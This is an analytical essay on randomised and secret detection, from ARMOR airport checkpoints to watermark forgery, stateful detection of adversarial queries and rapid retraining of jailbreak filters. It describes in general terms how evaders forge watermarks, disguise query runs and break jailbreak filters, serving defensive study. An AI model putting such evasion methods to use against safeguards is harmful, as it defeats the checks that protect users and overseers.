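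In August 2007 police at Los Angeles airport began using a program called ARMOR to choose at random which roads would have checkpoints, and in November they extended it to dog patrols. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) models the contest as a Stackelberg game. The police commit to a probability of guarding each target, attackers learn these probabilities by watching, and each attacker picks the target that suits him best. ARMOR calculates the probabilities that give the police the best outcome, given how attackers will respond. It allows for several types of attacker, because the police don't know whether they will face a smuggler or a terrorist.

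In one of their examples, the police have two checkpoints for three roads. Roads A and B lead to valuable targets and road C to a minor one. A likely solution is to guard A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15% of the time, and B and C 15% of the time. A and B are each unguarded 15% of the time, and C is unguarded 70% of the time.

Suppose a checkpoint always stops the attacker, and an attack is worth 4.67 to him by road A or B and 1 by road C. Under the weighted odds, he gains an average of 0.7 whichever road he chooses. If the police gave the three pairs equal odds, each road would be open a third of the time, and he could gain an average of 1.56 by choosing A or B. The weighted odds cut his expected gain by more than half with the same number of officers.

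In calculations for the airport's dog patrols, three teams with ARMOR's odds did better than six teams with equal odds. For one Friday, the police's calculated score was 1.37 with the three teams and −1.47 with the six. The calculations use the same payoffs that ARMOR optimises, so they show how much the weighting matters only if those payoffs are right. Taylor and colleagues also report that ARMOR's odds beat equal odds against paid volunteers in a game about stealing pirates' treasure.

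The evidence from the airport itself is weaker. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms, but nobody knows how many the old schedule would have found. A larger budget had also let the police run several checkpoints at once. Nobody can count the attacks that people decided against, either.

### What an attacker gains by seeing the layout

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) describes an intruder who is already inside a computer network and wants to reach a critical machine. In the paper's smallest example, he can take either of two short routes, each through one other machine, or a long route through two. If he meets no sensor, he completes a short route before the next inspection 80% of the time and the long one 35% of the time. The defender can place one sensor on any of the four intermediate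 machines.

If the intruder can see the sensor, he takes a short route that avoids it and succeeds 80% of the time, wherever the sensor is. If he can't see it and it is equally likely to be on any of the four machines, his success rate on a short route falls to 60%. The defender could do better by tossing a coin to decide which of the two short routes gets the sensor. The intruder would then have a 40% chance of success on either short route and 35% on the long one. Kouam and Rass don't allow the defender to randomise because they think organisations find it hard to carry out random decisions, although the Los Angeles police have done so with software.

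Hiding the sensor layout doesn't always help. Kouam and Rass also analysed the MiR100, a robot that moves goods around factories and in which most routes to a critical component pass through a few bottlenecks. The best places for sensors and the intruder's chances of success were the same whether or not he could see the sensors.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, model an attacker who can attack several targets at once. In their example, two routes lead to different targets and the defender has one perfect sensor. If an attack goes undetected, the attacker's payoff is 3 and the defender's is −1. If it is detected, the attacker's payoff is −1 and the defender's is 1.

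| What the attacker knows | What he attacks | Attacker's average payoff | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the sensor is | the route without it | 3 | −1 |
| Only that a fair coin decides | both routes | 2 | 0 |

When the sensor is hidden, each route is worth 3/2 − 1/2 = 1 to the attacker, so he tries both. The number of attacks doubles, but the defender still does better because one of the two always fails. So a rise in attempts after a defender starts randomising is not a sign that randomising has failed. Lin and colleagues also show that randomising is no better than the best fixed layout if the attacker sees which layout was drawn before he acts.

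### Random watermark keys

A company can also randomise a watermark to make it harder to forge. A forger wants to put the company's mark on text its model would refuse to write, so that the company gets the blame. He collects thousands of marked texts and learns to imitate the pattern. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme in which the company draws one of several keys for each answer, whereas in Meta's split-key design both keys mark every text. The detector tries all the keys and accepts a text as genuine only if it finds exactly one. A forger who can't tell which key marked which text learns a blend of them, so the detector tends to find several keys in his forgeries.

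If each of *r* keys has the same independent probability *p* of showing up in a forgery, the chance that exactly one does is

*rp*(1 − *p*)^(*r*−1).

With four keys, the forger's chance of success peaks at 42%, when *p* is 25%. A forger who imitates the marks more strongly does worse, and if *p* is 80%, he succeeds less than 3% of the time. Adding more keys lowers the peak only slowly, and never below 37%.

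The table shows how often forgeries succeeded in one set of tests, counting only texts that were also harmful. The middle column shows results for a detector that uses random keys but accepts a text with any number of them.

| Number of keys | Detector accepts one or more | Detector accepts exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 68% | 50% |
| 4 | 51% | 21% |
| 8 | 35% | 12% |

Across four "green list" watermarks, using four keys reduced the success rate of this kind of forgery from 64–87% to 15–26%. For forgers who trained a model to imitate the marked texts directly, the success rate fell from 74–82% to 1–6%.

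These forgers could not sort their samples by key. In tests by Aremu and colleagues, forgers given samples labelled by key succeeded up to 65% of the time. Forgers who sorted the samples themselves reached 62% against Unigram, a watermark that favours the same words throughout a text. Against another watermark, SelfHash, forgers with 5,000 samples per key reached 45% if they knew its settings and 1% or less if they didn't. In one test with 1,000 samples per key, though, forgers who didn't know the settings still reached 35%. By Kerckhoffs's standard, a defender should plan for 45%, because the settings are part of the method.

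Aremu and colleagues also assume that the forger can't use the detector. He therefore has to publish forgeries without knowing which ones will pass, and each failure may leave evidence. If each forgery has a 50% chance of setting off two or more keys, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five forgeries will do so. However, the scheme does nothing to prevent watermark removal. The strongest rewriting method they tested defeated about 90% of marks whether there was one key or four. The scheme might also add little to Claude's watermark, since Carmona and colleagues found that the published version of that type was already hard to forge.

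### Looking for runs of similar queries

An evader who can't see inside a detector can still learn about it by submitting many slightly different versions of one item. A defender who records queries can look for such runs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes an early example for image classifiers. The detector converts each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures that look alike have similar lists. It flags a new query if its average distance from the closest stored queries falls below a threshold.

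*Blacklight* (2020) pointed out that this detector cleared its memory after each detection, which helped a persistent evader with several accounts. Blacklight compares compact fingerprints of the pictures. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports early results in which Blacklight reduced the success of leading attacks to as little as 0%. A service that catches a run of similar queries can refuse to answer them or ban the account, so the evader can no longer retry without penalty.

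Later attacks designed to evade these detectors did much better by making their queries look less alike while still learning from them. The early figure of 0% therefore describes evaders who were not trying to avoid this kind of detector. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) concludes that comparing queries one pair at a time is too fragile. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes also looking at how the classifier's answers change over a sequence of queries, since an evader's progress leaves a pattern there too.

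### How much to keep secret

Keeping a detector secret denies evaders feedback. The SelfHash results suggest that hiding a detector's settings can also help, though not reliably. The NeurIPS organisers gave a similar reason for refusing to discuss their hidden prompts.

The main objection to secret detectors is that outsiders can't test them. Taylor and colleagues note that data about a security system's set-up and performance may be classified. Pita and colleagues could not reveal how many types of attacker the airport police plan for, so they used two in their published tests. If a secret detector has a high false positive rate, the people it wrongly flags may be the first to notice, and they will struggle to prove it. The owner may also be slow to learn that the detector has stopped working if the only outsiders studying it are evaders.

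Secrets also leak. An employee may reveal the layout of a network's sensors, or an evader may query a classifier many times to build a working copy and practise on it. In the small network that Kouam and Rass studied, a leak would raise the intruder's success from 60% to 80%. A defender who didn't know about the leak would have no reason to move the sensor.

ARMOR needs much less secrecy, because the police have to hide only where the next checkpoints will be, and only for a short time. Television stations, newspapers and *Newsweek* all covered it. Taylor and colleagues argue that this publicity may have deterred some attackers, and that it did no harm because ARMOR's design already assumes attackers know the odds.

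If a detector uses a random draw or a key, its owner can therefore publish the method and its error rates and keep only the draw or key secret. An ordinary trained classifier has neither, but its owner can hide its scores and inner workings from the public while giving independent testers enough access to measure its error rates. This lets outsiders check the owner's claims to some extent, but the testers could also leak information about the detector.

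### Retraining after one example

Attackers have publicly broken some leading jailbreak defences within hours of their release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how well a filter could recover after a few attacks had succeeded, instead of looking for one that could withstand every attack.

Researchers tested six kinds of jailbreak on three models, including GPT-4o, each with a filter that screened incoming requests. The defender saw one successful example of each kind, and a language model then made 1,000 attempts per kind to write similar jailbreaks. The researchers retrained the filter on these together with harmless requests. Afterwards, new attacks of the same kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Variants the filter had not seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often.

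Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the researchers retrained the filter on the original examples alone, compared with 1.3% when they also used the imitations. Blocking requests that matched certain text patterns also worked well against the original kinds of jailbreak, but much less well against variants.

The researchers prepared the variants in advance, so none was a response to the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that evaders who knew how the filter was updated might design attacks around it. They also assume that a company can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, but it can't respond to attacks it never notices.

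Anthropic can update its Constitutional Classifiers in a similar way, with examples that a language model generates. But retraining is only part of the delay, because a company also has to notice the problem and test the solution. Pangram released its update ten weeks after GPT-5.4 came out.

### When speed matters more than strength

Suppose evaders discover a new attack and use it *N* times a day. A share *p* of attempts pass until the defender updates the detector after *D* days, and a smaller share *p*′ pass after that. Over *T* days, the number that pass is

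*N* × [*pD* + *p*′(*T* − *D*)].

The table compares two detectors that face 1,000 attempts a day for 70 days. The strong detector lets through 2% of attempts, but its owner needs all 70 days to update it. The weak one lets through 20%, but its owner updates it after two days. The reductions after the update are the ones Peng and colleagues found for familiar attacks and for variants.

| Detector | Pass before update | Pass after update | Total |
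|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, slow update | 1,400 | none within 70 days | 1,400 |
| Weak, fast update, 240-fold reduction | 400 | 57 | 457 |
| Weak, fast update, 15-fold reduction | 400 | 907 | 1,307 |

The weak detector lets through fewer attacks in both cases. But its advantage nearly disappears if evaders switch to variants that the update only partly stops. The rate of new attacks also matters. If evaders find one every 30 days, the fast defender has an unanswered attack for two days in every 30, while the slow defender soon has at least two at any time.

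Counting successes makes sense for spam or fake reviews, where each success does a little harm, but not when a single success could be disastrous. An evader who makes five independent attempts in one afternoon has a 67% chance of at least one success against the weak detector and a 10% chance against the strong one. An update two days later comes too late to prevent the harm. Rapid response also requires a successful attack to learn from. Peng and colleagues suggest paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, so that the first person to find one is more likely to be honest.

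Frequent inspection helps proportionally more against attacks that take longer. In the model by Kouam and Rass, an intruder who averages two steps between inspections completes a five-step route before the next inspection 13% of the time. Doubling the inspection rate would cut this to 3%. For a two-step route, it would cut the success rate only from 44% to 25%.

### Costs to honest users and outside scrutiny

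Random checks treat similar people differently, since one driver may meet a checkpoint while another who poses the same risk does not. Outsiders also need a long record to tell whether the police are following the published odds. During the same shift, ARMOR's police used one checkpoint 5% of the time one week and 24% the next. Such a difference could come from chance alone or from an officer who kept overriding the program.

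A company that uses random watermark keys fails to recognise some of its own text. With four keys, the detector by Aremu and colleagues missed up to 3% of genuine marked texts. The detector also needs a higher threshold for each key to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, so it may miss marked text after fewer edits. If an honest user combines passages from several answers, the result can match two keys and look like a forgery. Aremu and colleagues recommend that a person review such texts before anyone is accused.

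To monitor queries, a service must keep some record of what people submit. The deletion rule in the EU's Code of Practice allows little monitoring of this kind for watermark detectors. Innocent queries, like an attacker's, are also often similar to one another. A photographer may upload ten shots of the same scene, and a student may check several drafts of an essay she wrote herself. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set their threshold to flag 0.1% of training images sent in random order, but real users don't send images that way. Even at that rate, a service that banned people after one flag would lose many of its most active honest users.

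Every updating method that Peng and colleagues tested made the system refuse more harmless requests, though retraining the filter had only a small effect. A defender in a hurry may not discover such errors in time. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, the defender has to test about 3,000 harmless examples that resemble what users are sending now, and none can be flagged.

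Frequent updates also make independent studies outdated. Karr and colleagues' results for Pangram 3.2, for example, are weak evidence about an accusation based on the current version. Detector companies could reduce this problem by recording which version produced each verdict and keeping old versions available to researchers.
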